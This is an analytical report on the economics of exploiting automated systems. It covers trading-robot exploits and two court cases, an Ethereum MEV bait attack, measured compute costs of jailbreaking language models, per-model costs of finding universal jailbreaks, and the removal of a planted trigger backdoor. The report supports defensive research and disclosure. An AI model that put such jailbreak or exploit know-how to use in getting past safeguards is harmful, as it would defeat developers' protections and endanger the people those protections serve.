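The market maker learned to profit from buy orders but lost money on sell orders, apparently because it held shares while the price fell. The TWAP program paid less in both cases. On buy orders, then, both benefited, which could not happen in a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, where an exploiter can gain only what its victim loses. In a market, a trader can profit at the expense of other traders, or earn money by supplying shares that the program would otherwise have bought at a higher price.

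The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training against the program from the effect of adding a market maker. The program's baseline slippage was measured in a market without this agent, so adding even an ordinary market maker might have lowered it. Jafree and colleagues had another market maker that hadn't trained against the program, but it had learned in a market with less trading and couldn't be used in this one. The agent that trained against the program could only place or cancel offers at the best available prices, so it couldn't make the quick purchase of 20,000 shares in the earlier example. It was also rewarded for its own profit, so it wasn't trying to find the most damaging response to the program.

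Longer training didn't help. After 246 episodes, the agent held about the same inventory whether the program was buying or selling, so the researchers tested the version from episode 140. They suggest giving future agents the time and a memory so they can learn when the next slice is due.

Results from a simulator may not carry over to real markets. In the simulator, each trade makes further trades more likely, a pattern that also appears in real data. But Naviglio, Bormetti and colleagues (2025), in *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?*, argue that models fitted to such data exaggerate how much one trade triggers others. Purchases often follow purchases because several funds are carrying out orders they had already planned, but a fitted model may treat a new buyer's trade as the cause. A simulated exploiter could then learn to profit from purchases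 that wouldn't happen in a real market. The market maker also received its signal without having to infer it, whereas the fast traders in the Swedish study took hours to recognize an order.

Execution programs can also be learned. Karpe and Fang (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation*, trained one that sometimes ended up trading equal slices, so a learned program can be as predictable as a hand-written one. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) learned to trade more at the beginning or end of its period. A detector that looks only for equal slices would miss this pattern, but an exploiter trained against the agent might learn it.

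### Data, speed and capital at risk

Compute is a small part of the attacker's cost here. The 140 training episodes in Jafree and colleagues' experiment simulated less than 12 hours of trading. A TWAP program also takes little effort to build, so the development-cost ratio is a poor guide to who has the advantage. The fund's stake is the money in its orders.

Data is harder to get. To train a detector, a firm needs trades known to belong to the same order, and funds normally keep those records private. Van Kervel and Menkveld had to get their records from the four investors. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) offers a cheaper substitute by building artificial large orders out of public trades. The artificial orders reproduce the known average effects of large orders on prices, but a firm would still have to learn the habits of a particular fund's program from real trades.

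Speed matters most when several firms recognize the same order, since the first to act gets the cheapest shares. The fastest traders in Hasbrouck and Saar's data responded to market events within 2 to 3 milliseconds. Speed alone doesn't explain the Swedish results, because the firms there changed direction only when they were hours into an order. Van Kervel and Menkveld suspect that these firms' advantage came from combining large amounts of data over those hours.

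The attacker also needs capital. The 20,000 shares in the worked example cost about $1 million, and an ordinary price move could wipe out the profit from several successful trades. By contrast, an exploiter can lose a million practice games against a downloaded Go program because no money is staked on the games.

A fund can cheaply change its schedule by varying the time and size of its slices. It can also slow down, as the investors in the Swedish study did. Those investors' share of trading volume fell by about half after the fast traders began buying alongside them. Slowing down can cost the fund money, though, because the price may move against it before it finishes.

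These changes make it harder for an attacker to learn from experience. The four investors in the Swedish study placed an average of about 48 large orders each per month. At that rate, a firm targeting one of them would need about three months to see the 140 orders in the earlier estimate, and the investor could change its program several times before then. A firm that watched the whole market would collect examples faster, but it would mostly learn habits that many programs share.

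## Two exploits of trading programs that went to court

The fast traders in Sweden took hours to recognize a fund's order, but two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, needed only a few trades to work out how a different kind of program behaved. It was a market maker on the Oslo stock exchange and belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers. Both men made money by trading against it manually in the winter of 2007–08, and prosecutors later charged them with market manipulation. In 2023, two brothers in the United States took about $25 million from cryptocurrency trading bots in 12 seconds, and prosecutors charged them with fraud. All four won in court, after about two years of proceedings in Norway and two and a half in the United States.

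### A robot that moved its prices after every trade

Timber Hill's robot quoted prices all day and earned the gap between its bid and its asking price. Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, describes the flaw the two traders found. Whenever someone bought shares from the robot, however few, it canceled the rest of its offer and raised both its prices.

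Raising prices makes sense after a large purchase, which may come from a well-informed buyer, but much less sense after a tiny one. The robot raised its prices even then, so Larsen and Veiby could buy a large block at the original price, push the price up with small purchases, and then sell everything back to the robot.

Here is one such cycle with invented prices. The robot starts by bidding 100 kroner and asking 101, for up to 2,000 shares each way, and moves both prices by half a krone after every trade:

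| Trader's action | Price paid or received | Robot's bid afterward | Robot's asking price afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 2,000 shares | 101.00 | 100.50 | 101.50 |
| Buys 100 | 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |
| Buys 100 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Buys 100 | 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |
| Buys 100 | 103.00 | 102.50 | 103.50 |
| Buys 100 | 103.50 | 103.00 | 104.00 |
| Sells 2,000 | 103.00 | 102.50 | 103.50 |
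| Sells 500 | 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |

The trader pays 253,250 kroner and gets back 257,250, a profit of 4,000 before commission. The 500 shares from the small purchases sell for exactly what they cost, so all the profit comes from the first block. Let $s$ be the gap between the robot's two prices, $d$ the amount it moves them after each trade and $n$ the number of small purchases. The profit on each share in the first block is

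$$(n+1)\,d - s$$

With these numbers, the first small purchase only makes up for the gap. Each one after that adds half a krone per share.

The cycle would lose money if the robot scaled its price changes to the size of each trade. Suppose it moved its prices by half a krone for a trade of 2,000 shares and by proportionally less for smaller trades. The five small purchases would then raise its bid by only an eighth of a krone in total, and the trader would lose about 1,460 kroner.

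Larsen and Veiby also ran the cycle in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They used it in three thinly traded shares, where other people's orders were less likely to interrupt the cycle. They usually finished within a few minutes, but still sometimes lost money.

### Automatic alarms and two convictions

The two men didn't know each other and had found the flaw separately. The judgment leaves out their names, but Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* gives them, and *Norwegian traders convicted for outsmarting US stock broker algorithm* reports which sentence each received:

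| | Veiby | Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered by the charges | November 21, 2007 to March 31, 2008 | January 9 to March 14, 2008 |
| Charged cases | 42 | 30 |
| Gain before commission | 243,000 kroner | 156,442 kroner |
| Average gain per case | 5,800 kroner | 5,200 kroner |
| Suspended prison sentence, 2010 | 120 days | 90 days |
| Confiscation ordered, 2010 | 165,000 kroner | 105,000 kroner |

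Together they gained about 400,000 kroner, roughly $75,000 at the time. Almost all of it came from Timber Hill.

Their trading repeatedly set off automatic alarms at the exchange. On March 14, 2008, the price of one of the shares swung so much that the exchange halted trading in it. The exchange examined well over 100 cases, as its head of investigations, Kjøde, reported in *Robotsaken* (2010). In most of them, three member firms accounted for 80% to 90% of the volume, which would have made the pattern easier to spot.

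Prosecutors charged both men in June 2010. The men faced up to six years in prison, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*. The district court convicted them that October. It found that they had made the small trades only to provoke a reaction from the robot, and that this had given the rest of the market misleading signals. An appeals court acquitted them a year later, and the prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court.

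### Why the Supreme Court acquitted

All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the trades fit the legal definition of market manipulation. The small purchases suggested demand that didn't exist, and they produced artificial prices. These prices lasted only minutes, but the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011, in a case where the price lasted one second, that an artificial price doesn't have to last for any minimum time.

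However, Norwegian courts can acquit someone whose actions fit the wording of a criminal law if legislators did not mean to punish such conduct. On May 2, 2012, the court voted three to two to acquit both men under this exception. Judge Webster, who wrote the majority opinion, noted that they had traded openly and given no false information. Expert witnesses had testified that the market generally accepted such trading. The men were also small traders who had mostly bought fewer shares than the robot offered, so other traders had little reason to think the shares were underpriced.

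Webster also credited them with removing an inefficiency, because Timber Hill had stopped adjusting its prices this way. She was wary of using criminal penalties to stop investors from adapting to a program's predictable behavior, but wrote that she had reached her conclusion with some doubt.

Judge Tønder, who wrote the dissent, saw no legitimate reason for the trades, because the two men had created artificial prices only to profit from them. If they had wanted to expose the flaw, they could have reported it to the financial regulator. He also rejected the comparison with outsmarting a bad human trader. A person who kept losing money this way would soon stop, but the robot kept trading for months because its owners had not noticed the problem.

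Tønder also questioned whether only Timber Hill was affected. A manager at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the share price). This weakens the majority's view that the trading did little harm to the market, although nobody showed that anyone besides Timber Hill had lost money.

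### How sandwich bots make money

The American case involved Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a public record of cryptocurrency transactions. The network adds transactions in batches called blocks, and computers called validators take turns proposing the next block. New transactions wait in a queue that anyone can read.

"Sandwich bots" search this queue for large purchases. Suppose a token costs $1.00 and a customer submits an order large enough to raise its price by 10 cents. A bot buys first and pushes the price to $1.05. The customer's order then raises it to $1.15, and the bot sells for a profit at close to that price. The customer pays about 5 cents more per token than they would have without the bot. Traders call profits made from the order of transactions "maximal extractable value", or MEV.

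To do this, a bot needs its purchase, the customer's order and its sale to stay in that sequence. A validator who could read the block before committing to it might rearrange the trades and take the bot's money. Most validators therefore use software called MEV-Boost, in which an intermediary called a relay hides a block's contents until the validator signs a promise to publish the block unchanged.

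### Eight bait trades and two blocks

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who both studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a validator of their own. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) describe what they did in April 2023:

1. They submitted eight purchases as bait just before their validator's turn to propose a block. Several bots responded by arranging to buy the same tokens first and sell them afterward.
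2. A relay called Ultrasound offered their validator a block that contained the bots' trades. The validator signed it with two important fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay didn't check those fields, so it revealed the contents.
3. The network rejected the invalid block, which left room for another. The brothers put together a new block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait purchases with sales of the same tokens.
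4. The bots bought large amounts and drove up the price. The brothers sold at that price, leaving the bots with nearly worthless tokens and losses of about $25 million.

The bots were as predictable as Timber Hill's robot, because a large enough purchase reliably prompted them to trade. But the brothers also needed the relay's error to see the bots' trades in time to change the transactions that followed them.

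Prosecutors said the brothers had plotted for months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The brothers also needed capital, both for tokens to sell to the bots and for the deposit then required to run a validator, which was 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. The network expelled their validator for signing two blocks in the same turn and fined it about 1 ether, which was trivial compared with $25 million.

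A relay could block this attack by checking the two fields before it reveals anything. It could also send the signed block to the network before showing the validator the contents, so that a replacement would arrive too late. Either repair would protect every bot that uses the relay without requiring the owners to change their strategies.

### A hung jury and an acquittal

A grand jury indicted the brothers in May 2024 on charges including wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. It was the first US criminal case to center on MEV. At the trial, which began in October 2025, prosecutors called the operation a "high-speed bait-and-switch" that tampered with how the network checks transactions. The defense argued that it was a legitimate trading strategy. The bots were also trying to profit at other traders' expense when they responded to the bait.

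The two sides also disagreed about whether the brothers could be guilty without knowing their actions were illegal. Prosecutors argued that they could. The jurors could not agree on a verdict, and DL News reports that they told the judge some of them had cried and many had not slept. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial that November.

Prosecutors wanted a new trial, but on November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person who receives it, and she found that prosecutors had not proved one. The bait trades were not a promise to the bots, since placing an order in the public queue doesn't mean agreeing to let a bot profit from it. The zeros in two fields of the signed block were false, but the relay never checked those fields and would have released the contents whatever they contained. This is a narrow distinction, because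 the relay did rely on receiving a signed block.

The prosecution had also argued that validators have a duty to behave honestly. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that Clarke accepted that the scheme might have "frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design. But she described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment with no terms of use and none of the safeguards of a regulated market. She also compared the case to Avraham Eisenberg's. He exploited the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets in 2022, and his fraud case ended in 2025 on similar grounds.

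### Many small uses or one large one

The two exploits differed greatly in what they took to find and how often the attackers could use them:

| | Timber Hill's robot | Ethereum bots |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the exploit | A few trades | Months of planning, according to prosecutors |
| Use covered by the charges | 72 cases in a little over four months | One operation lasting 12 seconds |
| Total gain | About 400,000 kroner | About $25 million |
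| From charges to final acquittal | 23 months | 30 months |

Information Age reports that Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper the robot was "fairly obvious" and that its behavior became clear after he traded against it a few times. At the invented prices used earlier, buying 100 shares and selling them straight back costs 50 kroner plus commission, so 20 such tests would cost only about 1,000 kroner plus commission. The program was simple enough for a person to work out from how it responded to trades, without a copy of it, while the attackers of KataGo had to train against their own copy for hundreds of GPU-days.

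Timber Hill and the owners of the Ethereum bots have not made public what it cost to develop or repair their programs, so a development-cost ratio can't be calculated in either case. Timber Hill's losses give some idea of what a repair was worth, since the trades covered by the charges cost it about 3,000 kroner a day. Webster suggested that a firm might reasonably accept such losses if a better program would cost more. That holds only while few people know about the flaw, because the robot would have lost far more if dozens of traders had copied the method.

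The brothers made all their profit from the Ethereum exploit at once, so a quick repair could not reduce it. They also had little chance of using the exploit for long unnoticed, because the bots' owners could see their losses immediately and the network keeps a public record of every block it accepts.

### What a prosecution costs the attacker

An attacker who stands to lose only the profit from an exploit has little reason not to try, because some attackers are never charged. The Norwegian district court confiscated 270,000 kroner from the two traders, about two thirds of what they had gained before commission. The real deterrents are prison, legal fees and time, and an acquittal spares the defendant only prison. Anton Peraire-Bueno said his family and friends had "rearranged their lives around this case".

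Suppose that defending a case costs an attacker 500,000 kroner in fees and lost work, whatever the verdict. If one in ten people who use an exploit like Larsen's face charges, the expected cost is 50,000 kroner, about a third of what he gained. If one in three do, it is 167,000 kroner, more than he gained, even without counting the risk of prison. The same costs would hardly matter to someone who expected to make $25 million, though a theft of that size is more likely to attract prosecutors and a long sentence. Legal risk therefore best deters attackers who make small profits, provided that the authorities notice them.

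An attacker can reduce some of this risk by trading openly, which counted in Larsen and Veiby's favor. But open trading makes it easier for the victim to notice the exploit and fix the program. Tønder would have also expected traders to ask the regulator before continuing, which would probably have ended the exploit at once. Secrecy keeps an exploit working longer but can look like evidence of guilt. Clarke found that the Peraire-Buenos had concealed their plans, but she did not think this was enough to prove fraud.

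The owner of an exploitable program may face legal trouble too. Kjøde reports that many people asked the Oslo exchange whether Timber Hill had been careless in letting a machine trade this way. Prosecutors decided not to charge the firm, but Kjøde suggested it might have broken the exchange's own rules.

Neither acquittal guarantees that the next attacker will avoid conviction. A month after the Norwegian judgment, Knudsen (2012), the prosecutor who had argued the case, asked in his presentation *Robotsaken* whether people were now free to manipulate a market when the other party is a robot. He noted that courts would still have to judge each case on its facts, that the majority had been in doubt, and that new EU rules were coming. Clarke limited her ruling to the charges in front of her and left open whether the brothers had committed other crimes. She also stressed that no regulated market's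 rules had prohibited their trades, a defense that someone who set similar bait on a stock exchange would not have.

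## Attack and defence compute for language models

As with the trading programs, outsiders can't calculate a development-compute ratio for the leading closed language models of 2026, because their developers don't publish training compute. The ratio would be of little use here even with those figures, because a single attack takes so little compute.

Most published attacks of this kind are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation jailbreaks take on open models, including Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The attack that needed the least computation succeeded on half of the requests after an average of 22.8 trillion arithmetic operations per request. The attack that needed the most took 399.7 trillion.

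*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this model trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The smaller attack used one part in 19 billion of that compute, and the larger attack one part in 1.1 billion. The larger attack used over 17 times as much compute as the smaller one, but both are negligible next to the training run. A more useful measure is how much more compute an attack needs when a developer spends more compute on defence.

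### What doubling the defense buys

Howe's team, which included Tseng and Gleave from the Go research, measured attack and defense compute on the same models. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. For six of the seven tasks, they turned the models into classifiers that choose between two answers, such as whether an email is spam or which of two chatbot replies is less harmful. The seventh task tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests.

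Attacks on classifiers were easy to score because an attack succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the classifier get wrong.

Size alone did not reliably protect the models. On film reviews, the same attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model over 50 times larger than another was easier to attack.

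The researchers then used adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 examples and trained the model on 1,000, some attacked and some ordinary. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. They count the search for attacks, as well as the training, as defence compute. KataGo's developers, by contrast, got most of their attacks from other people, so they didn't spend compute finding them.

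Finally, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If $A$ is the attack compute and $D$ the defense compute, a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes means that

$$A = kD^s$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line and $k$ depends on the model. Doubling the defense compute multiplies the attack compute by $2^s$. These are the results for some invented slopes:

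| Slope | Attack compute after defense compute doubles | Defense compute needed to double attack compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |

The slopes were below 1 at every model size on the spam task, so the attacker's success rate rises if both sides double their compute. The slopes were even lower when the attacker used a variation the model had not trained against.

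The slope describes how attack compute grows with defense compute, so it can be below 1 whether attacks take more compute than defense or less. In these experiments, the attacker starts again for every input, while the developer runs the defense once to protect every input. The largest Pythia model's defense included 1,000 practice attacks, so fooling it on a single email takes far less compute than the developer used, but fooling it on a million emails may take far more. The Go attackers, by contrast, trained the ring exploiter once and could then use it in every game.

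### Why larger models may favor the defender

In Howe and colleagues' results, larger models have a higher $k$, the compute an attacker needs at a given level of defense. If the slope is 0.5 and a larger model has four times the $k$ of a smaller one, the smaller model would need 16 times as much adversarial training as the larger one to be equally hard to attack. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. However, the defense compute excludes the extra compute needed to build and run the larger model, so only developers who wanted a larger model anyway would get this gain without using more compute.

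Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, quantified part of this trend by reanalyzing data Howe's team had released. He registered his method and decision rule before looking at the results, which made it harder to choose an analysis for its striking answer. He asked how much compute it took to reduce attack success on the spam task to 10% for eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

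The defence compute needed grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it needed about 33 times as much defence compute. Pretraining compute (the compute used to build the model before any defensive adjustment) grows in direct proportion to size in this family, so defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

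Howe and colleagues attacked each of these models with the same number of steps, and the compute per step is proportional to model size. A full-length attack on the largest model therefore took about 340 times as much compute as one on the smallest, while defending the largest took 33 times as much as defending the smallest. This fits the shift toward defence that Howe's team saw.

The exponent might be too low. To keep total compute similar, Howe's team gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest five, and the practice attacks grew stronger over those rounds. The small models therefore spent longer on weak practice attacks, which may have inflated their defence compute. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

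The exponent was also below 1 on three other tasks, although the evidence on one of them was too weak to support a conclusion under Canale's rule. All of these results depend on training against the same kind of attack used in the test. None of the models trained against a weaker kind reached the 10% target, and their lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%.

### Scale and the price of cheap attacks

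An attacker doesn't have to use the method that a developer has made expensive. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three methods on 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten attempts at each. The most expensive requires the model's weights. The middle one pays for a second language model to help with the attack, and the cheapest needs neither. The table gives the average compute per request at the point where half of the requests had succeeded, in trillions of operations:

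| Attack | Compute, 0.5 billion parameters | Compute, 7 billion parameters | Increase | Success after ten attempts, small and large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% and 73% |
| Middle | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% and 97% |
| Cheapest | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% and 94% |

Part of the difference between the increases comes from what the researchers counted. The attack that uses the most compute runs the target over 100 times per step, so its compute rises almost in proportion to the target's size. The attack that uses the least runs the target once, and then a judge model with 8 billion parameters checks the answer. The judge is larger than either target and reads more text than the target writes, so it accounts for most of this attack's compute with either target. If a person read the answers instead, the attack would not need the judge's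 compute.

The success rates support the same conclusion, and they don't depend on how the researchers counted compute. The larger model stopped over a quarter of the requests made with the attack that used the most compute, but only 6% of those made with the attack that used the least. A developer who measured safety only with the most compute-intensive attack would overestimate how much the larger scale had helped.

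Further training meant to improve a model can also reduce the compute needed to attack it. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of its training. After the first stage of instruction training, the most efficient attack needed 52.4 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests. After two more stages, it needed 25.7 trillion, and its success rate after ten attempts had risen from 50% to 90%.

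Safety training had mixed effects. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, it raised the compute needed for the least compute-intensive attack by 16% and cut the middle attack's success rate from 98% to 75%. But the success rate of the most compute-intensive attack rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi's team suggests that the safety training used requests written in ordinary language, which left the model unprepared for the unusual text that this attack produces.

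An attacker without access to a model's weights can use another model to develop the compute-intensive attack. Attacks prepared on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion parameters. This success rate is much lower than the attack achieves against the model it targeted, just as the ring exploiter won few games against other Go programs. However, the attacker does most of the computation on a small model that anyone can run.

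None of the three attacks adapted to the model's defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better on the same models. All the models were open and had at most 8 billion parameters, so the compute needed to attack closed models has to be measured by testing those models directly.

### Expert hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with their developers' cooperation, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests and gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in the first system and over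 seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

The 10 minutes excludes most of the time needed to discover the attack, because the experts found a weakness that somebody else had already made public. They had to develop a new attack for the second system. So the comparison reflects both better safeguards and the lack of a published attack to start from.

The institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, but the time varies widely:

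- The type of request matters. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He leads the institute's team of testers.
- Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.
- More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition.

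The last result fits what Howe's team found in models without adversarial training. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards. That makes the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours the closest equivalent to Howe's slope for deployed models, but the slope can't be calculated because the companies have not published their safeguard budgets. Attack time grew 42-fold, which is faster than safeguard spending grew if the second developer spent 10 times as much as the first, but slower if it spent 100 times as much.

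The institute's testers could still get past chatbot safeguards in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier figure of seven hours was for biological requests, so the two aren't directly comparable. The testers also got past another system's safeguards with thousands of automated prompts.

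FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attack would cost a less skilled person using an automated toolkit, which can't be determined from hours of expert work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group led by Gleave, sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

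| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested, or $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |

The figures exclude the cost of building the toolkit, which they assume the attacker already has. They also assume that the attacker has little skill. For some models, an expert's help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The $14,000 is the estimated cost of finding an attack this way, and a better method might cost less.

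Someone who wants dangerous information can also choose whichever model containing it is cheapest to attack. That attack costs $58, and another developer's spending on safeguards won't raise the price. Having a choice of models matters less to an attacker who wants something only one victim has, such as a company's money or customer data.

Unlike the attacks in Howe's experiments, a universal jailbreak can be reused. Suppose an attacker spends $14,000 to find one that works on 75% of requests. Each success costs about $19 if the attacker makes 1,000 requests, but nearly $1,900 if the developer stops the attack after 10. The attacker's cost per success therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer learns of the attack and repairs the model.

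### How quickly developers patch known attacks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. The delay often comes before then, they argue, because outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find. Someone who fears punishment for testing a model may keep quiet, and the attack then stays usable.

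The repair of one weakness can be roughly dated. In August 2025, Kowal, Timm and colleagues found that many leading models agreed to persuade people to commit crimes when simply asked, so an attacker did not need to search for an exploit. They followed up on this in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that OpenAI and Google made fixes after hearing about the problem, which improved the latest versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

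By February 2026, the newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied with such requests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them, even though Google had improved its predecessor within months. Kowal and colleagues tested the models at only two points in time, so their results show that the successful repairs took less than six months, but not exactly how long each one took.

A repair takes much less work when the developer knows exactly what to remove. In a second study, Canale planted a behavior in Qwen2.5 models that appeared only after a particular trigger. Training that included the trigger removed the behavior within 128 to 256 examples. Safety training without the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes. KataGo's repairs followed the same pattern.

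Developers can't repair open-weight models that people have already downloaded. They can release a better version, but an attacker can keep using the old one. An attack therefore needs to be developed only once, and it stays useful for as long as the old version has something the attacker wants.

### From small classifiers to deployed agents

The classifier results apply most directly to the filters that companies place around their models, because these filters are often classifiers that make the same kind of decision as the models in Howe's experiments. However, attackers usually have less access to these filters. The main attack in the experiments needs the model's weights, while a customer of a closed service sees only the replies and may lose the account after too many suspicious requests. Attacking such a service therefore probably takes more compute than the experiments measured, at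 least for that method.

Other differences could make a deployed system easier to attack. An agent reads web pages, emails and messages from strangers, so an attacker has many places to try. A 2% success rate also offers less protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance, 35 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The number needed could be higher or lower, because every attempt may fail on some inputs while attempts on others may succeed easily.

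The evidence is also limited in model size. The largest classifier that Howe's team trained against attacks had 11.6 billion parameters, and the largest in Canale's reanalysis had 2.6 billion. Canale found signs that the compute needed for defence rises faster among the larger models, but this could be due to chance, and he makes no claim about current frontier models. Larger chat versions of Qwen2.5 were harder to attack, but these models had already received safety training, and the largest tested had 14 billion parameters.

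The slope below 1 is good evidence about one defense against one family of attacks, and a reason to measure deployed models the same way. It is weak evidence about whether the attacker or the defender will have the advantage when an agent handles money. A classifier is either right or wrong, and a model facing a jailbreak attempt either helps or refuses, but an agent bargaining over a price can lose a little in every deal without doing anything its developer trained it to refuse. Filters and refusal training would therefore not necessarily stop the loss.

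## Language-model agents that negotiate and buy

Major multinational companies have begun using AI agents to negotiate for them, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). An opponent can get a better deal from such an agent by bargaining well, which should work against most agents. It can also mislead the agent about what it is buying. Or it can exploit a flaw in one particular agent, in which case its advantage should shrink or disappear against others, as when the ring exploiter beat KataGo but lost to human beginners. Only this last kind of opponent is comparable to the Go exploiters, so the key test is how a trained negotiator does against agents it wasn't trained against.

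### A buyer trained against one seller

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer against a fixed seller. Both started as the same Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They haggled over products from Amazon listings, and neither knew the other's limit. If the buyer's budget is $B$, the seller's cost is $C$ and they agree on price $P$, the buyer's reward is

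$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

When the budget exceeds the cost, this is the buyer's share of the surplus, which is the budget minus the cost. The buyer gets zero if there is no deal and −1 if it offers more than its budget.

Training took 60 rounds of 512 negotiations, or 30,720 in total. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. After about 12 rounds, its offers were so low that the seller kept walking away, so the buyer raised them. It later lowered them again but still closed about 90% of possible deals. For a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24, the untrained buyer opened at $50, revealed its $56 budget and paid all of it. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30, which gave it 79% of the surplus.

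Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer on 128 new products, against both the familiar seller and a GPT-5.4 seller it had never met:

| Buyer | Average reward against the familiar seller | Average reward against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 30 billion parameters | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| Trained, 30 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The trained buyer earned 1.9 times as much as GPT-5.4 against the familiar seller and 2.2 times as much against the new one. If it had only learned the first seller's quirks, this advantage should have shrunk. The reported average reward of 0.41 may be too high, though. A quarter of those negotiations ended without a deal, yet the paper also gives 0.41 as the buyer's share in completed deals. If 0.41 is really that share, the average reward would be about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's.

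The experiment's software also stopped the seller from accepting less than its cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to exploit the seller by persuading it to sell at a loss.

### A seller that beats one buyer and not another

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, found a narrower advantage. They trained sellers from Google's open Gemma 4 models, with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to negotiate contracts of seven to ten terms against frozen copies of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The seller's score runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with −0.3 for no deal. Each seller then played 1,152 test negotiations, half against GPT-5.6-Terra and half against Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which had appeared in training.

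One of the smallest sellers trained at ten times the standard learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Its scores below, and those of its untrained version, are calculated from its overall average and the reported gap between the two buyers:

| Seller | Score against GPT-5.6-Terra | Score against Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 2.3 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.40 |
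| Trained at ten times the standard rate | 0.56 | 0.39 |
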